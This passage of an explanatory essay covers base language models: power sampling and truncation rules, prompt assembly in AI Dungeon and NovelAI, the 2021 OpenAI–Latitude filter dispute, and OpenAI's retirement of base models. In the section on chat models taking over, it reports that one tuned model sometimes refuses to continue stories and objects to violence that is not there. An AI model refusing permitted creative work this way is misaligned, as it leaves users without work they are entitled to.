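Nguyen and colleagues have withdrawn their claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which rested on a keyword search with many false matches. Their remaining defence is that people usually pick a temperature and leave it, so rules should be compared at the same temperature. On that view, min-p is a safeguard for users who like high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each rule at its best settings and find no clear lead for min-p. Their comparison is more useful to someone willing to adjust the settings, although it covers only one benchmark and provides little evidence about fiction.

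### Sharpening whole texts

A low temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead sharpen the distribution over complete texts. They sample a text x in proportion to p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1, and call this the power distribution. Sampling at a temperature of 1/α does not produce the same distribution.

Suppose a solution can begin with step A or step B. Step A leads to one complete solution, with a probability of 0.40, and step B leads to three, each with a probability of 0.20. The model therefore begins with A 40% of the time and with B 60%. With α = 2, sampling at a low temperature squares these totals (0.16 against 0.36) and begins with A only 31% of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the complete solutions (0.16 against 3 × 0.04 = 0.12) and begins with A 57% of the time. It favours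 a first step that leads to one likely solution over a first step that leads to several less likely ones.

Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because that would mean adding up p(x)^α over every possible text. Karan and Du use a standard workaround, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The software generates a draft, picks a random position in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It then keeps the new version x′ or returns to the old version x, with a probability of keeping the new one of

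A = min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The impossible sum cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the rewrite is sampled from the model's plain probabilities and the two versions are equally long, the fraction reduces to the ratio of the new passage's probability to the old one's, raised to the power α − 1. With α = 4, a rewrite half as probable as the old passage is then accepted one time in eight. Karan and Du use α = 4, rewrite at a temperature of 1/4, and build the text in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewriting attempts per block.

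They compared this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers, in this case to maths problems. The scores are percentages of problems solved on MATH500 (competition maths), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
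| Power distribution | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained with GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power distribution | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Trained with GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

The method comes close to GRPO on maths and beats it on programming, which the GRPO models weren't trained on. But most of its improvement over plain sampling comes from lowering the temperature, which accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500 with the maths model. The power distribution adds between 1.5 and 9.8 points to the low-temperature scores, and 1.5 points on GPQA is three questions. The two models also have identical plain-sampling scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which is either a coincidence or a copying error. The third "base" model that Karan and Du tested, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is a chat model.

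Karan and Du also found that power sampling kept its answers varied. With several attempts allowed at each MATH500 problem, it solved more problems than the GRPO model did. However, it generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as usual for an answer of average length.

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce that computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the algorithm wastes computation because it picks positions to rewrite at random, while the power distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few points where the next token is uncertain. The method in *Power-SMC* (2026) builds texts from left to right and runs 7 to 40 times faster. It matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

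All of this assumes that a base model's more probable answers are more often correct, a premise that *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, states outright. The premise looks weaker on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a difficult maths competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method solved 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling and less than greedy decoding's 11.11%. On the 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.75%, against 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% for greedy decoding.

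The method also damaged the AIME outputs. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Holtzman and colleagues' results make this unsurprising, since pushing a base model towards its most probable texts pushes it towards loops. Sharpening probably helps where solutions are short and the model is already often right, and fails where they are long. However, the AIME test differed slightly from the original method. It split a limit of 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks, apparently of about 512 tokens each, and still allowed only ten rewriting attempts per block. Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more attempts.

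### Reading samples as a forecast

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) groups temperature and the truncation rules together as "sampling adaptors", functions that change the model's distribution before the software samples from it. Only ancestral sampling leaves the distribution unchanged. The change matters when someone uses a base model to estimate an event's probability from the share of samples that contain it, but a novelist can ignore it.

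Suppose the five tokens in the earlier example are five possible results of an election. Top-k with k = 3 never produces the last two, so a thousand samples would suggest that they can't happen, although the model gives them a combined probability of 15%. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 50% favourite into a 77% favourite. Sharpening the five results with α = 4, as Karan and Du do with texts, makes it 97%. These methods are useful when the question has one right answer and the model favours it, but they're a bad way to find out how uncertain the model is.

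The distortion builds up over a long text. If top-p cuts 5% of the probability at every step, only about one in 28,500 texts of 200 tokens drawn by pure sampling could also have come from top-p. Rare events are probably lost more often than common ones, because a surprising development usually has to begin with a surprising word. Post-training also narrows the range of outputs, so using a chat model doesn't avoid the problem.

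If the software records the original probability p(y) and the altered probability p′(y) of each sampled text, the user can undo some of this distortion by weighting each text by p(y)/p′(y) when counting. With a temperature of 2, a sample of the most likely result would count as 0.50/0.340 = 1.47 and a sample of the least likely as 0.05/0.107 = 0.47, which returns the weighted shares to the model's original probabilities. For long texts, the weights vary so much that a few samples can dominate the count. Truncation can't be undone this way, because a text that the rule excludes is never sampled.

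Pure sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids the distortion but brings back the unreliable tail, so a long forecast may become incoherent before it reaches the event it is meant to predict. Short forecasts are easier. If the prompt is written so that the next token answers the question, the user can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling.

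## Interactive fiction built on base models

Most people who learned to steer base models were researchers and enthusiasts, but two commercial products let the public do it too. In AI Dungeon, players type what their character does and a model writes what happens next. In NovelAI, subscribers write a story and a model continues it. Both products show how well ordinary users can steer a base model, although both companies modified their models somewhat after pretraining.

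### AI Dungeon

The Utah start-up Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure built on GPT-2, in December 2019. Earlier text adventures accepted only the commands their authors had planned for. *2019*, a history of the game, explains that GPT-2 generated all the text after the opening, so a player could try anything. A hundred thousand people played in the first week, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Within six weeks the game had over a million players and 6 million stories.

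OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and in July Latitude began offering paying players a GPT-3 version of its game, called Dragon. Simonite (2021) reports in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that OpenAI's marketing used the game as an example of what the technology could do. Janelle Shane, who writes about odd things that language models produce, told Publishers Weekly in *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) that GPT-3 was noticeably more coherent than its predecessor, but that some of its responses were "downright offensive".

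Players didn't need to know anything about prompting. Each action they typed became the next line of the document, and they could ask for another reply if they disliked the first, which is a simple form of curation. Latitude had also trained the model further on stories, so players didn't have to establish that the text was fiction.

### Fitting a story into a prompt

A model can process only so many tokens at once, a limit called its context window. For NovelAI's models of 2021 and 2022, the limit was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A story outgrows that in one sitting, and the model then has no access to how it began. Both products therefore build a new prompt before every reply, using four main kinds of text:

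- the most recent part of the story
- a memory block, with facts that must always be present
- an author's note about style or genre, placed near the end
- entries about people, places and objects, which the software inserts only when a keyword appears in the recent text

AI Dungeon calls the memory block Plot Essentials and the keyword entries Story Cards. NovelAI calls them Memory and the Lorebook.

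The author's note is a text box that applies document framing. Latitude's *All About Author's Note* explains that AI Dungeon puts the note in square brackets because authors in the training stories often used brackets to comment on their own work. The model therefore treats the note as a description of what comes next, not as part of the plot. The note has more influence near the end of the prompt than it would at the top. Latitude recommends no more than three or four sentences, since the model may otherwise give the note too much weight and neglect recent events in the story.

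Keyword entries save space because a description of a distant city takes up no tokens until someone mentions the city. NovelAI's *Lorebook* lets writers decide how much of the recent story to search for the keyword (up to 10,000 characters), how many tokens the entry may use, and where in the prompt it goes. The matching is literal, so if the only keyword for a sailor called Tobin is his name and the recent text calls him "the old sailor", the software leaves his entry out and the model may invent a new past for him. The model also never receives an entry's title, so if the entry's text doesn't name Tobin, the model may not be able to tell that it describes him.

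Writers can also set when text enters the prompt and how long it stays. In NovelAI's *Advanced Settings*, the code {+3~10,-2:Example} inserts the word "Example" one line above the end of the prompt, starting three steps later and lasting for ten. NovelAI suggests using this for a cursed object that a character has picked up.

### A prompt of 4,000 tokens

According to Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*, some parts of the prompt have priority, including the instructions, the memory block, the author's note and the player's last action. Together these may fill up to 70% of the context. About a quarter of what remains goes to Story Cards, half to the recent story, and a quarter to the Memory Bank, a store of earlier events from which the software picks the most relevant.

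Suppose the context is 4,000 tokens and the priority parts take up 800, which leaves 3,200 to divide. The table lists the parts in the order the model receives them. Its contents are invented, and it omits the few tokens that AI Dungeon keeps as a buffer.

| Part | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Instructions | 250 | Write in the second person, and don't decide what the player does |
| Plot Essentials | 300 | You are Mara, keeper of the lighthouse at Skell |
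| Story Cards | up to 800 | Tobin is a sailor who lost his brother on the rocks |
| Story Summary | 150 | The lamp has gone out three times this month |
| Memory Bank | up to 800 | Mara found a brass key in the boathouse |
| History | about 1,600 | The latest pages of the story |
| Author's Note | 60 | [A slow, quiet ghost story] |
| Last Action | 40 | You ask Tobin who put out the lamp |

The software searches the last eight actions for keywords, one action for every hundred of the 800 tokens available for Story Cards. Tobin's card is included because the player has just named him. If an action and its reply average 100 tokens each, the history goes back about 16 entries. Anything earlier reaches the model only through the summary, the Memory Bank or a card.

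Now suppose the player has written a lot of background. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, the Plot Essentials 1,500, the summary 600, and the author's note and last action 100 each. The total of 3,300 exceeds the 70% cap of 2,800, so the software keeps the last action, the author's note, the Plot Essentials and the instructions in full, and cuts the summary to its first 100 tokens. That leaves 1,200 tokens for everything else, and about 600 go to the history. The background meant to help the model know the world better therefore displaces more than half of the recent story.

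### The filter of April 2021

Simonite's report was the first full public account of a dispute between OpenAI and Latitude. A new monitoring system at OpenAI had found players typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want." Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) summarises Simonite's report.

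Latitude's later *OpenAI and Filters* says instead that the company learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and approached OpenAI itself. Both accounts could be partly true, and both companies had reasons to present themselves as the one that acted. They agree that OpenAI insisted on a change. Latitude says it supported OpenAI's policy banning this content, and that OpenAI then made it choose between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex in general and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of models, and Latitude thought it might be cut off.

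Latitude rushed out its own filter in April as a test, and admitted in a blog post quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that it hadn't told players in advance. The filter made obvious mistakes, such as blocking "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", an example given in TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* (2021). It also wrongly banned some players. Players learned that moderators were reading private stories, and the game's rating on Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6.

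Mistakes like these are hard to avoid when few passages break the rule. Suppose one passage in a thousand does, and a filter flags 95% of those but also 1% of the rest. In 100,000 passages, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so about 91% of its flags are wrong. Somebody then has to read the flagged text, or the company has to punish people based on the filter alone. Latitude did both, and ended manual moderation in August 2021.

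Players weren't always to blame for what the model wrote. Some of them found unsafe text in the stories Latitude had used to train the model further. Latitude removed that text and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data. The game still produced forbidden scenes, and some players lost their accounts over passages they hadn't written. I think this is the strongest reason for a provider to be wary of selling a base model to the public. A chat model may refuse to write such a scene, but a base model hasn't been trained to refuse.

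Monitoring also led to a leak of players' stories. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook* reports that in May 2021 someone posted about 100 excerpts on the message board 4chan. OpenAI traced the leak to a contractor who labelled text for its effort to detect this kind of content. Latitude says it hadn't known that OpenAI was sharing the stories.

In August the companies agreed on a compromise, which Techdirt quotes. When a player's text set off OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would write the reply and the player could carry on. Latitude later changed its main model supplier. It now uses rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies to each action so that the player can get another if one fails the filter. Latitude says it never moderates unpublished stories.

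### NovelAI's models

Anlatan launched NovelAI on 16 June 2021, less than two months after Latitude introduced its filter. The timing suggests it attracted some of AI Dungeon's unhappy players. NovelAI depended less on any one supplier because it started from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. NovelAI's *Models* gives the history below, and *Story Settings*, an unofficial guide, identifies the model behind Calliope.

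| Model | Released | Parameters | Starting point | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calliope | June 2021 | 2.7 billion | GPT-Neo | Base model further trained on fiction |
| Sigurd | June 2021 | 6 billion | GPT-J | Base model further trained on fiction |
| Euterpe | January 2022 | 13 billion | Fairseq | Base model further trained on fiction |
| Krake | March 2022 | 20 billion | GPT-NeoX | Base model further trained on fiction |
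| Clio | May 2023 | 3 billion | In-house | Own base model further trained on fiction |
| Kayra | July 2023 | 13 billion | In-house | Own base model further trained on fiction |
| Erato | September 2024 | 70 billion | Llama 3 70B Base | Base model further trained on fiction |
| GLM-4.6 | October 2025 | 355 billion | Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 | Chat model, unmodified |
| Xialong | March 2026 | 355 billion | Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 | Chat model further trained on fiction |

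NovelAI's page dates Calliope to July 2021, but this must be a mistake, because according to the same page Calliope came out with the service in June. Clio and Kayra can also follow instructions through an add-on module, so they are slightly less purely base models than the table suggests.

No model in the table is a plain base model. Anlatan trained all of them on stories except GLM-4.6. But a model trained on extra fiction still predicts documents, as code-davinci-002 did after training on extra code, so the models up to Erato continue a text and don't act as assistants.

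Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, stopped building its own models from scratch because it couldn't match the models others released for free. Its model Kayra was trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion. NovelAI's *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024) explained the change and the plan to train Llama on a further 400 to 500 billion tokens.

Adapting Llama was still a large investment, and NovelAI said it took more computation than training Kayra from scratch. A simple estimate agrees. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. That product is about 2.1 × 10²² for Kayra (13 billion × 1.6 trillion) and 2.8 to 3.5 × 10²² for Erato, the adapted Llama model (70 billion × 400 to 500 billion). A company that wanted only a polite writing assistant would have had little reason to spend so much on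 a base model.

### Chat models take over

As of 2026, the largest models in both products began as chat models. NovelAI still offers Erato and Kayra alongside GLM-4.6 and Xialong. Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences* lists Muse and Wayfarer Small 2, which have 12 billion parameters each and come from a Mistral base model. Most of the others are chat models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu AI, some with extra training on stories. Latitude calls one of them, Gemma 31B, "a base Google model", but it is Google's chat version, and "base" here means only that Latitude hasn't trained it further.

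Further training can also change a base model's style. Latitude started Muse from a base model, then trained it on text written by other companies' leading models and with direct preference optimization, which shifts a model towards the preferred of two outputs. Muse is therefore a post-trained model, though Latitude trained it for storytelling rather than answering questions.

As NovelAI's models have changed, its users now rely less on framing a document and more on asking the model for what they want. NovelAI's settings for placing entries at an exact point in the prompt don't work with GLM-4.6 or Xialong. GLM-4.6 users get a system prompt for standing instructions and can write the first words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. GLM-4.6 has no explicit support for the line giving author, title, tags and genre that NovelAI writers put at the top of a story. In Xialong's text-adventure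 mode, the software sends the player's actions as instructions.

Players complain when a model behaves like an assistant in the middle of a story. Latitude warns that Hermes 3 70B, a tuned version of Meta's Llama, sometimes stops with "Sorry, I'm not comfortable continuing this story", and sometimes objects to violence or mature content in stories that have none. Its advice for other models includes how to stop characters interviewing each other and how to cut similes. To reduce repetition, Latitude offers a setting that switches at random between several models. NovelAI advertises that, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning, Xialong gives "genuinely different outcomes on retries" and more varied names.

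This suggests that people will pay for fiction without an assistant's voice, but it doesn't show that they want base models as such. NovelAI publishes no measurements with its claim about Xialong, which started from a chat model. An outsider with a subscription could check the claim by having Erato, GLM-4.6 and Xialong each introduce a character 100 times from the same opening, then counting the different names. Latitude reports that many players consider DeepSeek V4 Pro, a chat model with 1.6 trillion parameters, better than most alternatives. Size and coherence may matter more to them than variety. NovelAI's survival doesn't clearly show demand for its text models, because it also sells image generation and was producing about 4.8 million images a day by June 2024.

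Rivals have moved further towards chat models. DreamRunner, another story game, announced a choice of 14 models from six providers in its *February 2026 Update* (2026). The models it names include versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek, all chat models.

Latitude still runs AI Dungeon, but its newest product gives the model a smaller role. Latitude (2026) opened Voyage, a role-playing game for up to eight players, to the public on 26 August. Separate software, the World Engine, keeps track of characters, places and consequences, and the model turns the results into prose. Nick Walton, Latitude's founder, said that players wanted characters who remember what they did and quests with a proper arc, and that a single model couldn't deliver this. Keyword entries and author's notes had only partly fixed this weakness, because they put facts in the prompt without ensuring that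 the model's output is consistent with them. Walton was promoting a new product, and it is too early to tell whether players will prefer it to a game the model generates entirely.

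## How commercial providers withdrew base models

Latitude's 2021 dispute with OpenAI over AI Dungeon's filter showed how much a product built on a rented base model depends on the model's provider. Researchers and hobbyists also depended on OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI moved its customers away from base models in stages, and most other sellers of language models either did the same or never offered base models.

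### Four steps that people confuse

A provider can move customers off a model in four ways, and accounts of the end of base models often run them together.

- A changed default affects customers who don't ask for a particular model. Anyone who names the old model still gets it.
- A "legacy" label marks a model or endpoint that will get no more updates. It keeps working, but customers can expect the provider to retire it at some point.
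- A deprecation notice announces a retirement and its date. The model is deprecated from that moment, and it works until the date arrives.
- A shutdown is the date itself, after which the model stops accepting requests.

The last three definitions come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a dated list of every model and endpoint the company has retired or plans to retire. Customers often get these definitions wrong. In a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*, one person explained how to call the models through the completions endpoint. Another wrongly replied that OpenAI had deprecated both models that January and replaced them with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI had shut down the original davinci that January, and davinci-002 was its replacement. OpenAI didn't deprecate davinci-002 until September 2025.

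Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, uses the word "deprecated" differently from OpenAI. In Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, new customers can no longer get a deprecated model, but customers who already have it keep it until its "retirement", Microsoft's word for a shutdown. Both companies deprecated davinci on 6 July 2023. OpenAI's customers could keep using it for six more months, but Azure customers who didn't already have it could no longer get it from that day.

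"Base model" also has a second meaning in these notices. When OpenAI writes about fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, the "base model" is whatever model the customer started from, often a chat model. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists GPT-4 Turbo and o1 as "base models" in this sense, though both are post-trained. A headline about OpenAI retiring base models may therefore not be about models that only predict text.

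### OpenAI's record

The table gives the main steps. Most dates are from OpenAI's list, and the release date of babbage-002 and davinci-002 is from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software products lose support.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Kind of step | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Made InstructGPT models the default | Changed default | – |
| 20 March 2023 | Announced the end of the Codex models on 23 March | Deprecation notice | 3 days |
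| 6 July 2023 | Labelled the completions endpoint "legacy" | Legacy label | – |
| 6 July 2023 | Announced the end of ada, babbage, curie and davinci | Deprecation notice | 182 days |
| 22 August 2023 | Released babbage-002 and davinci-002 | Replacement | – |
| 4 January 2024 | Shut down ada, babbage, curie and davinci | Shutdown | – |
| 29 August 2024 | Announced the end of new fine-tuning of babbage-002 and davinci-002 on 28 October | Deprecation notice | 60 days |
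| 26 September 2025 | Announced the end of babbage-002 and davinci-002 | Deprecation notice | 367 days |
| 28 September 2026 | Shut down babbage-002 and davinci-002 | Shutdown | – |

After the change of January 2022, which OpenAI announced together with the InstructGPT paper, customers could still get the base model by asking for davinci by name. But the change made the name "GPT-3" ambiguous. Before 2022 it nearly always meant a base model, and afterwards it could also mean the tuned model that OpenAI now offered first. Someone reading a paper from that period needs the exact model name to know which kind the researchers used, and even that can mislead, as text-davinci-002 did.

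### Three days' notice for Codex

OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 along with its other Codex models. According to OpenAI, it gave notice on 20 March 2023 and shut the models down on 23 March. Its current policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and allows as little as two weeks for preview models, so three days' notice would meet neither standard.

OpenAI also lists code-davinci-002 among the models it shut down on 4 January 2024. General access probably ended on the earlier March date, while researchers whom OpenAI approved kept the model for some time longer. OpenAI offered this arrangement after researchers protested.

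The second listing also suggests that code-davinci-002 was a base model. OpenAI put it under the heading "Base GPT models", beside ada, babbage, curie and davinci, which is better evidence than the second-hand accounts that disagree about its training. However, OpenAI recommended new base models to replace the other four and an instruction-tuned model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, to replace code-davinci-002. That may only mean that OpenAI thought a tuned model would serve programmers better.

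OpenAI edits old entries in the list. The March 2023 entry for Codex now recommends GPT-4o as the replacement, although GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The entry is good evidence of the dates, but it doesn't reliably show what OpenAI told customers at the time.

### July 2023 and the replacement models

OpenAI's announcement of 6 July 2023 did more to end public access to base models than any of the shutdowns. OpenAI said it had no plans to release new models publicly through the completions endpoint, the only one that takes raw text. The endpoint would stay open, and customers would keep some access to base models, since OpenAI had promised to replace ada and babbage with babbage-002, and curie and davinci with davinci-002. But they could expect no base model newer than those two.

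Despite their similar names, the replacements were different models. OpenAI lists a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 for davinci-002, but the original GPT-3 went on sale in June 2020, so the two can't have had the same training data. Davinci-002 cost $2 per million tokens, down from $20 for davinci. OpenAI also replaced four models of different sizes with two, which limited experiments that compare base models of different sizes from the same family.

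OpenAI planned to switch applications automatically, so that requests for "davinci" after 4 January 2024 would go to davinci-002 without any change to the code. This would help companies keep their products running, but a researcher would rather get an error message, because a script that runs normally gives no sign that a different model produced the new results.

Customers who had fine-tuned the old models had to fine-tune new ones, which OpenAI acknowledged was hard. Some chose babbage-002 or davinci-002. That option lasted about a year. On 28 October 2024, OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for both models and pointed customers to GPT-4o mini, a chat model. A customer who tried later got an error, though the documentation still listed the model as available for fine-tuning, and asked why in a forum post titled *Davinci-002 is not available for fine-tuning or does not exist*.

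The withdrawal also affected people who used base models to study how training changes behaviour. A base model is a clean starting point for these experiments because it has no assistant habits to remove first. After October 2024, OpenAI sold no model that could serve this purpose.

### The last shutdown

A developer who keeps a table of OpenAI's shutdown dates in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* recorded that codex-mini-latest was still working on 20 January 2026, four days after the date he had listed. OpenAI's list now gives 12 February for that model. Because scheduled dates can change, the September 2025 notice alone doesn't establish that babbage-002 and davinci-002 went offline a year later.

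Sources from after the scheduled shutdown indicate that it happened. Digital Matters reported on 7 October 2026 that both models had been shut down on 28 September, along with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it is a minor site and the same article misdates one of OpenAI's older notices. A late November copy of endoflife.date gives the same date for both models. Either site could have taken the date from OpenAI's schedule without checking that the models had stopped responding. The best confirmation is a November 2026 copy of OpenAI's own list, which gives every upcoming shutdown from 1 December onwards, with neither model among them.

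Versions that customers had fine-tuned got a few more weeks. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut them down on 23 October, and it recommended GPT-5.4 mini, a chat model, as the replacement. Several developers in the forum thread objected to the April notice, which covered many other models too. One wrote that customers had spent a disproportionate amount of time on their fine-tuned models and that simpler model selection wasn't a good enough reason to remove them. Another said he would rather move to Mistral or open models than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

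A few customers may still be able to use the retired models. OpenAI says it may in some cases provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, and asks customers to contact its sales team. It doesn't say which models qualify or what this costs, but the offer implies that OpenAI doesn't always delete a model when it shuts it down.

### Azure and the other sellers

Microsoft kept the original GPT-3 base models available longer than OpenAI did, but offered their replacements for a much shorter time. In May 2024 it planned to retire ada, babbage, curie, davinci and code-davinci-002 on 5 July, but its later list of retired models gives the date as 14 June. Azure customers who already had code-davinci-002 could therefore use it for almost 15 months after OpenAI first withdrew it. According to Microsoft, it retired babbage-002 and davinci-002 on 27 January 2025, 20 months before OpenAI's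 shutdown date for them.

In May 2024, Microsoft suggested babbage-002 and davinci-002 as replacements for the four original base models, but its later list leaves the replacement blank. Microsoft hosted the base versions of Meta's Llama 2 until June 2025 and recommends instruction-tuned Llama models in their place. Anyone who has the base versions can still run them elsewhere.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, opened its Jurassic-1 models to the public in August 2021. The largest was a base model with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Cohere, a Canadian company, sold a model called "base" alongside its instruction-tuned Command models. Both companies later concentrated on tuned models, and all of their text models on Microsoft's retired list, such as Jamba Instruct and Command R, are tuned.

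Google and Anthropic never sold the public access to a base version of their flagship models. Google's researchers published a great deal about the base version of PaLM, but the PaLM models that Google sold from 2023 were instruction-tuned. Anthropic's Claude was an assistant from its first public release. Anthropic offered a text completions endpoint for a while, but the model behind it, like text-davinci-002, was not a base model, and prompts were meant to be laid out as a dialogue between a human and an assistant.

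So the market for commercial base models was mostly OpenAI's, and OpenAI's decisions more or less settled its fate.

### The reasons OpenAI gives

OpenAI's stated reasons are low use and the cost of computing. In July 2023, four months after it opened, the chat endpoint accounted for 97% of GPT use through the API. OpenAI also said it wanted to make better use of its computing capacity, that structured prompts often gave better results, and that separating a user's text from the developer's instructions lowered the risk of prompt injection, in which text supplied by a user or a web page overrides those instructions. In its September 2025 notice, OpenAI again cited declining use, along with reliability and a simpler choice of models.

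Base models must have accounted for less than the remaining 3% in 2023, because that share also included text-davinci-003 and the other tuned models that customers reached through the completions endpoint. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for base models alone.

Low use raises the cost of each request, because a provider has to keep a model loaded on its machines whether or not anyone calls it. As a hypothetical example, a model that needs eight processors at $2 an hour each would cost about $140,000 a year to serve. At davinci-002's price of $2 per million tokens, customers would have to buy about 70 billion tokens a year to cover that. A provider short of processors would rather use them for a model in higher demand. OpenAI still gives this reason for other retirements. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), the company explains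 that withdrawing models two generations old frees computing power for newer ones.

Cost is a good reason to retire an old model. The usage figures are weaker evidence that nobody wanted base models, because OpenAI's own choices reduced their use. In 2023 davinci cost $20 per million tokens, while the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $1.50 for input and $2 for output. Davinci-002 was cheaper, but GPT-4o mini later cost one-thirteenth as much for input. OpenAI rated davinci-002's intelligence "Low" on its product page, and customers who wanted the newest abilities had no base model to buy. Falling use of the older models is therefore little evidence of what people would have paid for the base version of a current one.

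### Motives that outsiders can only infer

Safety and competition are the other likely motives, though this is an inference, because OpenAI mentions neither as a specific reason for ending babbage-002 or davinci-002.

Safety is a plausible motive for withdrawing base models, but the way OpenAI ended davinci-002 doesn't look like a response to danger. A base model hasn't learned to refuse, and the AI Dungeon affair had already caused OpenAI some embarrassment. OpenAI presented the change of default in 2022 partly as a safety improvement, since the InstructGPT models produced less toxic text, and its list of deprecations opens by describing its newer models as safer. But it gave davinci-002 a year's notice, twice the minimum, although its policy allows a shorter period when safety or compliance requires it. It had already sold the model for two years, and by then anyone could download much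 stronger base models, so withdrawing it protected the public very little.

The competitive motive is similar. A rival with access to a strong base model could measure the quality of the developer's pretraining directly, or collect output unaltered by post-training to use as training data. That can't have been much of a worry with davinci-002 in 2026, when its training data was five years old.

Both motives better explain a different decision, OpenAI's choice never to sell the public a base version of GPT-4 or any later model. Low use can't explain that choice, because there was no use to measure. The obstacle wasn't technical either, since OpenAI let some approved researchers work with GPT-4's base model. OpenAI may still have expected too little demand to justify the trouble, and an outsider can't tell how much weight each consideration had. In its announcements, OpenAI gave a fairly convincing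 reason for retiring its old base models but no reason for not replacing them.

### What researchers lost

The Codex notice caused the loudest protest from researchers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, estimated that week in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. Its parameters had never been public, so once OpenAI stopped serving the model, nobody outside the company could rerun those experiments to check them for mistakes or test a new method against the same model.

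OpenAI responded that researchers could keep using Codex through its researcher access programme. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that applicants had to fill in a form and wait for a decision, that OpenAI didn't clearly say who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and that access was temporary. Their objection holds up fairly well, since the final shutdown date for code-davinci-002 was less than ten months after the first. The programme helped people in the middle of a project, but not anyone who read one of the papers in 2025 and doubted a result.

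A changed default does much less harm, since researchers can avoid it by naming the model. A deprecation notice helps researchers by giving them time to rerun their work, but only if it reaches them. OpenAI's email about the January 2024 shutdown, quoted in the forum thread *Old models are already gone*, went to customers who had used one of the models in the previous 30 days. Someone who had published a study of davinci a year earlier and hadn't called the model since would have had to learn of the shutdown another way.

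Researchers can no longer repeat several of the studies described in earlier sections with the original models. Reynolds and McDonell's translation experiment used Babbage and Curie, which OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, so nobody can find out why their reruns scored differently from OpenAI's published results. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* used davinci-002 to generate part of its collection in 2025. Others can still analyse that text, but they can't generate more from the same model to check whether a pattern holds up.

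Saving outputs before a shutdown is cheap. Ten thousand prompts of 250 tokens each, with continuations of the same length, come to 5 million tokens, which cost $10 on davinci-002. If the token probabilities are saved too, others can check the original analysis and even compare how strongly a new sampling rule would favor each of the saved texts. The archive can't be used to answer questions that need new prompts, and new questions about base models usually need them because the output depends so much on the prompt. In October 2026 a user of OpenAI's forum asked whether anyone had archived outputs from a GPT-3.5 chat model that the company had shut down two years before, and by mid-November nobody had replied.

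## Should outside researchers get access to frontier base models?

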